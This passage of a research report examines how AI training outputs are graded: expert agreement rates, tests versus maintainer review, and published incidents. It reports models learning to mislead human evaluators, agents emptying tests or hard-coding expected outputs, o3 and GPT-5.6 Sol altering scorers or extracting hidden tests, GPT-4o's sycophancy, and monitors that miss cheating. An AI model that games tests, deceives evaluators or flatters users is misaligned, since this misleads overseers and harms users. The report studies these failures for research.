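where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. With p_e at about 50%, kappa for the Japanese physicians is 0.51, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Physicians who marked open-ended clinical answers in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) agreed 80% to 89% of the time, with kappa between 0.56 and 0.66. They hardly agreed on which questions were difficult, which matters to a developer who wants to send only the hard ones to experts.

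Agreement between experts also depends on which model wrote the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared a group of 90 physicians with a group of 45 on answers from 11 models, and macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 to 0.837. For the three models with the highest agreement, 5% to 7% of cases fell below 0.6, compared with more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Experts disagree more when they give one overall score to a complex piece of work. Two experts in *MedSkillAudit* (2026) rated 75 "skills", packages of instructions that extend what an AI agent can do in medical research. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average, and they put only 28 of the 75 skills in the same category. They had no shared examples to calibrate on. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study, two experts differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point improvement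 the researchers measured.

A much better result appears in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), where five experts rated diagnoses and prescriptions. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means that raters add no noise, ranged from 0.748 to 0.940. But those figures are for the average of all five ratings. For a single rater, the standard conversion is

$$r_1 = \frac{r_5}{5 - 4\,r_5}$$

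which gives 0.37 to 0.76. Averaging five opinions removes much of the noise, and it costs five times as much expert time.

### From agreement to an error rate

Training depends on how often a grader is right, and agreement gives only an indirect estimate of that. Suppose that every case has one correct verdict, and that each expert reaches it with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

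$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

HealthBench's 77.5% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. If the grader is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong responses, its J is 0.74, so random mistakes would slow training but not push it in the wrong direction.

An expert error rate of 13% is a serious problem on hard tasks. If a model is right 20% of the time, about 63% of the outputs the expert accepts are right. If it is right 2% of the time, only 12% are. Having two experts review each output, with a third to break ties, would cut the error rate to under 5%. This would take an average of 2.2 reviews per output, because the first two experts agree on most outputs. When the model is right 2% of the time, it would raise the share of accepted outputs that are right to about 30%.

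The assumptions behind these figures can fail in either direction. Some disagreements are not errors. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), clinicians answered questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer, and their answers matched directly on 65.2% of 500 items. Reviewers judged that 39.2% of the mismatches were interchangeable answers, 36.4% were differences of no clinical importance, and 8.4% were clinically significant. Agreement also fell from 83.3% on the benchmark's Level 1 questions to 61.4% on Level 3, but a second, smaller set of patients showed no such decline.

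Errors that experts share push the estimate the other way, because two people who miss the same fault still agree. A single expert can also be inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. On atypia, a borderline diagnosis, they repeated their first verdict only 53% of the time. HealthBench has no repeat readings, so its data cannot distinguish a tired or distracted physician from one who consistently reads a case differently.

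### Training on human approval

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large model as the judge and fitted a reward model to its judgments. They showed that training against the reward model eventually lowers the scores the judge gives. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training would also mislead people.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for a competition-style problem. Paying people to grade every attempt would have cost too much, so the researchers based the reward on a stand-in for human approval. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website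 where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, and showed them outputs from before and after training without saying which were which. The readers had 3 minutes per answer, and the students had 10 minutes per program. The false-positive rates below come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

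| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | All verdicts that were wrong, before | All verdicts that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while the models' accuracy barely changed. The trained models invented statistics and quotations to support wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote on the spot, although the model had never seen those tests. The programming evaluators were at least as careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

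For stories with the first reward model, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. Assuming right and wrong answers were about equally common, their J fell from 0.14 to −0.17, so training directly on their verdicts would have favoured wrong answers. However, reading a 5,000-token story in three minutes means reading more than 1,000 words a minute, so the experiment measured hurried judgment.

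Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later reviewed the code and argued, in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the set-up left the model almost no way to earn reward except by misleading people. The program cut each story to 482 tokens before the model saw it, which by GPT-4o's estimate left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the story, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

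The critics retrained with the Chatbot Arena reward, but used a newer model with room for the whole story and gave the reward model the story too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the stories short again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one setting and did not repeat the human study. Wen and his co-authors replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation.

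The critique changes the explanation of the human results, but the evaluators still accepted more wrong answers after training. Most of the models that misled them could not have found the right answer. Under the selection equation, when honest attempts rarely succeed, training favours whatever else wins approval. A developer could recreate these conditions without any bug, by training on tasks beyond the model's ability or giving reviewers too little time to check the sources. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that products trained on user feedback have shown it, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter people.

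### Judging a model as good as the judge

Zhang's study of leaky MBPP tests cites Dorner and colleagues (2024) on the limits of judges. They considered a developer who wants to measure a model's accuracy with few expert labels. Experts label some outputs, a cheaper judge labels many more, and the developer uses the outputs labeled by both to correct for the judge's bias. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, this can cut the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however the correction is done.

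A simple case shows where the half comes from. Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are right, with b at least one half, and let the judge's verdicts also be right with frequency b. If the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, the developer still needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original expert labels, where ρ is the correlation between the verdict and the truth. The judge is most useful when it accepts no wrong outputs and errs only by rejecting right ones. Then

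$$1 - \rho^2 = \frac{1}{2b}$$

With b at 80%, the developer still needs 62.5% of the labels, and the figure approaches 50% only as b approaches 100%. The judge in this calculation can also be a person. For example, one expert could look at each answer for ten minutes, while a panel supplies the true labels through a slower review.

Zhang also cites Zhou and colleagues (2025), who found that stronger models' errors in mathematics, factual knowledge and language reasoning are harder to detect. In an exploratory check on one benchmark, Zhang asked two leading models to judge their own wrong programs that had passed the tests, and they recognised few of the errors.

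The human data are less clear. In GDPval, experts agreed least about the strongest models, partly because these models' work was close in quality to the professional's. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians' agreement did not consistently track model ability, since GPT-5.2 was among the models they agreed about most.

### Help from AI reviewers

AI assistance could make an expert's review faster and more accurate. Researchers have tried models that break a task into parts, write test cases, criticise an answer or debate one another in front of a human judge. But Wen and colleagues pointed out that most of these studies had not checked whether the methods work on errors that look right. They tested one automated aid, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on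 the models in their experiment.

The clearest success so far is the audit of the *Annals of Mathematics* theorems, in which language models reported mistakes that expert reviewers had missed. A mathematician can check such a report quickly because it points to a particular line.

Experts can save much of their time by checking a list of suspected errors instead of reviewing the whole answer. In *One note in three* (2026), reviewers confirmed or rejected suspected errors in clinical notes that AI systems had written from consultations. A reviewer took under 90 seconds per item when the note and a supplied quotation were enough to decide. The item that took longest concerned a missing diagnosis, for which the reviewer had to read the whole transcript. At 90 seconds each, an expert could check ten suspected errors in 15 minutes, compared with 109 minutes for a review like those in GDPval, but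 would probably miss any error the list left out.

If each bad output has one serious fault and the AI reviewer misses 20% of these faults, an expert who checks only the AI's list of suspected faults will pass at least 20% of the bad outputs. That is worse than the 13% error rate estimated for an unaided physician. The expert may also simply trust the list. One reviewer in *One note in three* confirmed all 16 suspected errors, including decoys that an earlier check had rejected. The sample is small, but a developer can easily use the same safeguard by mixing known false reports into the list and counting how many the expert accepts.

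### Seeing what nobody wrote down

The best argument for reading outputs is that people notice faults they would not have thought to test for. In GDPval, the experts' written reasons for their choices showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues found stray black squares in more than half of its PDF files. They then wrote a general instruction for the model to turn its files into images and inspect them. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five points.

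An expert can also change standards immediately. Once they recognise a trick, they can fail the next output that uses it, with no new code and no risk that a stricter test will reject good work. But this helps only with the outputs they read, and reading four attempts in five, as the earlier shortcut example required, is impractical at 109 minutes each. A heavy penalty for each trick caught reduces the number of attempts the expert must read, but it also makes false accusations do more harm.

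Experts also notice some faults much more easily than others. A black square on a page is obvious, but a reader has to check the source to find an invented quotation in a long report. A model that learns to avoid visible faults will look better to a hurried reviewer whether or not its work has improved. Reviewers are more likely to detect real improvement if they check a few outputs against their sources than if they skim many.

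## Tests and expert review compared as tasks grow

Only a few studies have graded the same work with both tests and experts, and that work ranges from repairs of about 17 lines to changes of several hundred lines. In these studies, much less work passed expert review than passed the tests, but how much that counts against the tests depends on how reliable the experts were and what they looked for. Studies of whole programs and research papers have either compared tests with stricter tests or used experts alone.

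### Repairs of about 17 lines

The largest comparison comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In March 2026 it published reviews of 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems from three projects. The human fixes for these problems changed about 17 lines on average. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, said whether they would merge each patch into the project and gave a reason if they refused. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

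METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. On this scale the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their merge rates (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points.

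The average rates follow from these two gaps. If T is the share of attempts that pass the tests and M the share that the maintainers would merge, then

$$T - M = 34.9, \qquad T - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives M of about 23% and T of about 58%. The maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the patches that had passed the tests. Dividing by 0.68 raises this to 58%, so they would still refuse about two passing patches in five. METR describes the share as roughly half.

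The division is exact only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. Let τ be the share of good patches they accept, f the share of bad ones, and a the share of passing patches they accept. The share of passing patches that are good is then

$$g = \frac{a - f}{\tau - f}$$

With a at 39%, τ at 68% and f at zero, g is 58%. If the maintainers also accepted one bad patch in ten, g would be 51%. METR measured τ but not f, and it estimated τ from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put τ anywhere from about 55% to 81%. With f at zero, g would be 72% at the low end of that range and 49% at the high end.

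The maintainers seem to have rejected human patches over finishing touches, since on average they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable. They also reviewed old problems without their usual automatic checks, and a project's standards can change over the years.

Some AI patches that passed the tests did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. METR found that the reasons for rejecting patches shifted towards code quality as models improved, though GPT-5 was weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. If a developer wants only working code, passing a badly written patch that works is not a false positive. METR gave each model one attempt with no feedback, and expects better instructions would fix many of the problems.

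The tests also suggested that the models could handle much longer tasks than the maintainers' judgments did. METR estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' judgments. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are of similar length, so these estimates are unstable and the data can't show whether the gap between tests and maintainers widens on longer tasks.

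### Correct patches that fail the tests

METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the same tests reject good work. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of them (3.7%). OpenAI found serious faults in 59% of the hard problems it audited.

OpenAI counted problems whose tests or descriptions could cause a correct patch to fail, while METR counted correct patches among those that failed. On a hard problem, a patch can violate an unfair requirement and also be wrong, so a maintainer would be right to reject it. Suppose OpenAI's 59% applied to all 27 of METR's problems, and the maintainers accepted 68% of good patches. They would then accept a patch for about one problem if only 9% of the patches for problems with unfair tests were otherwise good.

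The reviewers may also have applied different standards. OpenAI counted a test as faulty if it required something the description left out, but a maintainer who knows the project may expect that feature anyway and reject a patch without it.

METR's 31 patches are a small, non-random sample from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one problem in 27 would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 19%. This matters because METR's main result assumes that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. If they would accept 3.7% of those patches (1 in 27), the adjusted gap shrinks from 24 points to about 22. If they would accept 19%, it shrinks to about 12.

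### Changes of several hundred lines

An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, covers larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The human versions changed more than 500 lines on average and took 1.3 hours. The model's work passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time (95% interval: ±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge.

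Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests, and none of the four was acceptable. That result is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 53%, which is close to the rates for the 17-line repairs. It therefore can't show that tests mislead more on larger changes.

The reviewers also used different criteria in the two studies. In 2025 METR counted missing tests and poor documentation as failures, but in 2026 it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. All four patches that passed the tests in 2025 lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar checks, and only one got the main function wrong. Ignoring the missing tests would not have made them acceptable, because every patch METR reviewed in that study had at least three of the five types of fault on its list.

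A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how close some patches came to being mergeable. METR estimated that the four passing patches needed an average of 26 more minutes to become mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the tasks. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. METR's staff made these estimates, which they call very rough, by comparing each patch with the human version.

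Reading the attempts also showed that in several runs the model had found the original human fix online. METR removed these runs, but a grader that only ran the finished code would have counted a copied fix as a success.

### Whole programs

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a 1,500-line program that reads a common data format to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. No reviewer could read every line of all of this code, and the researchers used a second, harder set of tests instead of experts.

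The agent gets a description and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature, and it can run these tests and revise its program many times. The held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. With s for the share of tests passed, the gap is

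$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap grew with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code (the paper's abstract rounds it to 28). The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. The fit is weak, with program size accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

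Part of the growth may come from how the researchers built the benchmark. They wrote about the same number of visible tests for large programs as for small ones, so the coverage of the large programs is much thinner:

| Lines in the reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
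| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

A developer who wrote tests in proportion to the code might see a smaller increase. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task and barely changed on several other tasks. It grew by 25 points for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions.

#### Exploitation or failure to fit the parts together

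Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but a program can have a large gap without any reward hacking. Suppose every feature works alone, and any two features work together 90% of the time. A query that combines four features involves six pairs, so if the pairs fail independently, it works 0.9⁶ of the time, or 53%. The visible score is 100% and the gap is 47 points, although the programmer was only careless about how the features fit together.

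Most of the gaps the researchers inspected by hand were of this type. The agents wrote separate code for each database feature, and the pieces did not share the information that a combined query needs. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Deliberate exploits were rare but extreme. In one compiler task, the agent stored the expected output of each visible test in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It scored 97% on the visible tests and zero on the held-out tests.

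An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The search program running the agent kept the table because its visible score was higher. No training took place, but a fixed grader had again selected the worse program.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if most gaps come from parts that do not fit together, because stronger models are better at integration. The stronger model in Rajan's audit found more exploits, so the smaller gaps do not mean that stronger models are worse at finding them. Stronger models also have less need to cheat.

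Another case shows more clearly that the gap can arise without exploitation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and nobody had developed it against SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected but accepted. Its developers had targeted a collection of over 900 C programs that checks only whether valid programs work. The held-out score may overstate the compiler's quality, since 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the same collection.

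More tests help when the agent could have integrated the parts but had no incentive to, as the database task suggests, but they help less when it lacks the ability.

#### Projects of several weeks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 projects that would each take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Hidden checks grade every project, and an AI agent also grades some of them by using the finished product through a browser. In one attempt to copy the chat program Slack, the server passed its tests, but the browser check showed that users could not get past the registration window.

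Agents also tampered with the tests. One project required rewriting Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers, with at least 3,000 passing tests. One agent emptied the existing tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. In 132 of 1,300 attempts (10.2%) across all projects, the agent deliberately tried to get around the grading, counting only exploits that left evidence in the record. None of these attempts earned a reward, because the researchers had added checks for tampering and had used AI agents to attack the tasks before release.

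### Research questions

Open-ended research is the hardest case for a written test, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for calls to the model, and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result. The reviewers gave scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

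The agents did the engineering without help, repairing rented computers, running hundreds of experiments and supplying code to reproduce their results. An automatic check that reran the code would probably have found little wrong, but a length check would have caught that both papers exceeded the nine-page limit.

The reviewers' main objections would have been hard to write as tests beforehand. The agents had chosen small or artificial datasets without good reason. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

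Kirgis and colleagues also had language models review the drafts. These reviewers raised many of the same faults and never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of the agents' own review process. But they mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. These results can't show how accurate the reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

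The researchers found no significant reward hacking. The agents usually dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Judging from the logs, the rejections therefore reflect poor research judgment. Nobody trained the agents on the reviewers' verdicts, though, so the experiment can't show what such training would encourage.

The reviewers judged only two papers, knew that AI had written them, and had already answered the questions themselves in their own way. Some of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon run its own research. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Ordinary conference review is less reliable than these confident rejections might suggest. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about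 half of the accepted papers.

### How time and error change with task size

None of these studies recorded how long the tests took to write, and the number of tests is a poor guide to the effort. In SWE-Marathon, a copy of a payments service has 12 tests, while a Java editing tool has 68,186 because the researchers could compare its responses with an existing tool's. Desai and colleagues cite a work from 2000 that puts testing at more than half of industrial software budgets. If the same share applied here, testing a project that took 400 hours to build would take at least another 400 hours, or 75 minutes per sample over 320 samples.

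Data on review time is also sparse. In GDPval, a review took 27% as long as a professional needed to do the task. Kirgis and colleagues say that an in-depth review of a research paper takes days, compared with the months its authors spent on it. That is a smaller share, but their reviewers had spent those months learning the subject. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took but did not publish the results.

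If writing tests took as long as doing the task, and reviewing a sample took 27% as long, tests would save time after about four samples, whatever the size of the task. But each proportion comes from a single figure, and nobody appears to have measured whether either stays constant as tasks grow.

The error rates of tests are better known than those of expert review. The tests passed about 36% of the AI patches that the maintainers would not have merged, according to METR's adjusted figures. SpecBench suggests that false passes become more common when programs grow but the number of tests does not. However, no study covered here varied task size while keeping the effort spent on tests in proportion.

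More tests can also raise the rate of false negatives. Suppose a program must pass every test, and one test in 10,000 requires a detail that the instructions leave open. A set of 3,600 independent tests would have about a 30% chance of including at least one such test. This figure is only an illustration, because real tests are not independent and test writers check them against a working solution.

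The largest unknown is how often experts accept bad work as it gets longer. Under the purity formula, this rate matters more as honest success becomes rarer, and every agent in SWE-Marathon succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts. METR measured how often maintainers refused good patches, not how often they accepted bad ones. Wen and colleagues counted the wrong answers that people accepted but did not vary task length. Researchers could measure this rate by planting known faults in work of increasing length and counting how many the reviewers miss.

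## Reports from the training of deployed models

The studies so far tested finished models or trained fairly small ones. Developers of commercial models rarely publish the graders they train with. Outsiders learn about flawed rewards in these models mainly from developers who explain something that went wrong and from evaluators who test the finished product.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on several reward signals, and the weight on each signal shapes the result. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each rating is one person's judgment of one output, but in training the ratings became part of an automatic grader. The updated model became sycophantic, trying to please people even when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered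 users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose that a flattering answer loses p under the primary signal and that each of k changes adds g to its reward. Training favours flattery when

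$$k\,g > p$$

If p is 0.20 and g is 0.09 (both invented numbers), one change adds 0.09 and two add 0.18, so the total reward still disfavors flattery. Three add 0.27, and the total favors it. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would find no problem. The example assumes that every change adds reward for flattery, but OpenAI describes only the user-feedback signal as a new reward.

OpenAI ran its standard test sets before the launch, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as the reward, so a bias towards agreeable answers in the reward would probably also appear in the test.

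The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had used the model at length and said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style and did not flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The episode is evidence for expert judgment, but OpenAI does not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is unclear how many good updates the company would block by acting on such doubts.

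OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the launch process measured it. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy to the launch process and committed to blocking a launch over testers' qualitative concerns even when A/B test results are good.

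OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no rerun of the update without the thumbs signal. It bases its case against that signal on its knowledge that user feedback in general can favour agreeable answers.

### One reward and the word "goblin"

A later case at OpenAI did less harm, but the company traced its cause much further. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of the two words asked colleagues to include them in the investigation.

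The increase did not look alarming until GPT-5.4, when the words became even more common. OpenAI then found them concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with the setting as without it.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Unlike Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage, this comparison needed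 no intact checker, because OpenAI examined the suspect reward's own scores. People who had read the outputs supplied the words to look for.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as training examples, and OpenAI found many examples containing these words in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4.

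A reuse count therefore understates how many outputs a grading error can affect, because it covers only the rollouts that the faulty grader scores. In this case the error also changed answers that the grader never scored, and outputs that showed the habit entered the training data of a later model.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction in Codex telling the model to avoid those words. Removing the reward signal fixes the grader, while the instruction only suppresses the habit in Codex.

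The cause was easier to find because "goblin" is a rare word that a text search can count. The same search identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident answers would not produce a rare word to search for, and users would be less likely to complain about it.

OpenAI chose to publish both accounts, and both concern faults that ordinary users could see. A developer may not disclose a more embarrassing fault, and it cannot report one it never noticed. The two cases are therefore almost no evidence of how often rewards go wrong, or of whether expert review of individual answers would have produced a better model for the same effort.

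### Exploits that human testers did not use

Outside evaluators can look for faults that a developer has not announced. METR tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks, one mainly about software (HCAST) and one about AI research (RE-Bench). METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or in at least 30% of runs, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually cheated in every run. It altered the scoring program, or found the answer that program had already computed and submitted it.

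While designing the tasks, METR tried them on people and AI agents, partly to make them hard to cheat on. The people who later did the tasks could earn more money with a higher score, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. People also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Testing a grader on human experts therefore gives little assurance that models won't cheat it.

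The model could see the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, which may be why cheating was so much more common there. METR adds that the tasks may also have been harder and that the software around the model was different, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Asking o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. On one task, METR added different instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. The model still planned to cheat in most runs, including 14 of the 20 in which the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences. When METR showed o3 one of its plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

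These runs did not train o3, so no reward was at stake. Because the tests probably resemble the environments developers train models in, METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training. The inference is reasonable, but METR did not examine OpenAI's training graders and cannot say which of them were at fault.

#### Counting exploits that nobody saw

METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores, where scores had no upper limit, and by using another AI model to flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so METR's staff reviewed the flagged runs by hand. On a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both methods found the same two cases. The monitoring model alone found two more, and inspecting high scores alone found one more.

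Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of animal populations. If the two methods find cases independently, with n₁ and n₂ cases each and m in common, the estimated total is

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{4 \times 3}{2} = 6$$

METR found five different cases, so the formula suggests that it missed about one. But the numbers are tiny, and the formula assumes that every case is equally easy to find. A subtle exploit that raises the score only a little could escape both methods, and the overlap between them would not reveal it. METR says that its counts may be a significant underestimate.

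Reading a run did not always show whether the model had cheated. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but it acknowledges that this is debatable.

#### Repairing the grader or punishing the model

METR warns that trying to stop cheating by giving a negative reward whenever a monitor catches it also rewards cheating that the monitor can't recognise. In the earlier shortcut example, a reward of −10 for each shortcut caught was enough to stop the shortcut when the expert read about 7% of attempts, but only because the expert always recognised it. If the model found a variant that the expert recognised one time in ten and otherwise accepted, the expert would have to read about 69% of attempts to stop it.

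METR suggests using the monitor to find the exploit and then fixing the scoring program, without penalising the model. This takes more work, because the repaired program must still accept legitimate solutions. METR wants more experiments on what happens when developers train against a monitor.

### How cheating distorts the measurement

Held-out tests fail as a check if the model exploits them too. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same software. The model designed some of its submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

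METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

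Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

A simple model shows why the treatments differ so much. Let k be the share of runs in which the model cheats, h its success rate in the others, and z the unknown share of the cheating runs that it would have solved honestly. Its honest success rate is

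$$(1-k)\,h + k\,z$$

Counting cheating as failure sets z to 0, counting it as success sets z to 1, and leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that z equals h. If the model cheats in 40% of runs and succeeds in half of the rest, these three methods give 30%, 70% and 50%. The honest rate must lie between 30% and 70%, and the scores alone can't narrow that range. If the model cheats mostly on tasks beyond its ability, z is near 0 and METR's standard method is about right, but z is higher if it cheats on tasks it could have done.

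METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

A developer who monitors training with held-out tests faces the same problem. On SpecBench, a model that learned to exploit both the visible and held-out tests would have a small gap between its scores on the two and still write bad programs.

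METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Current rates and what they count

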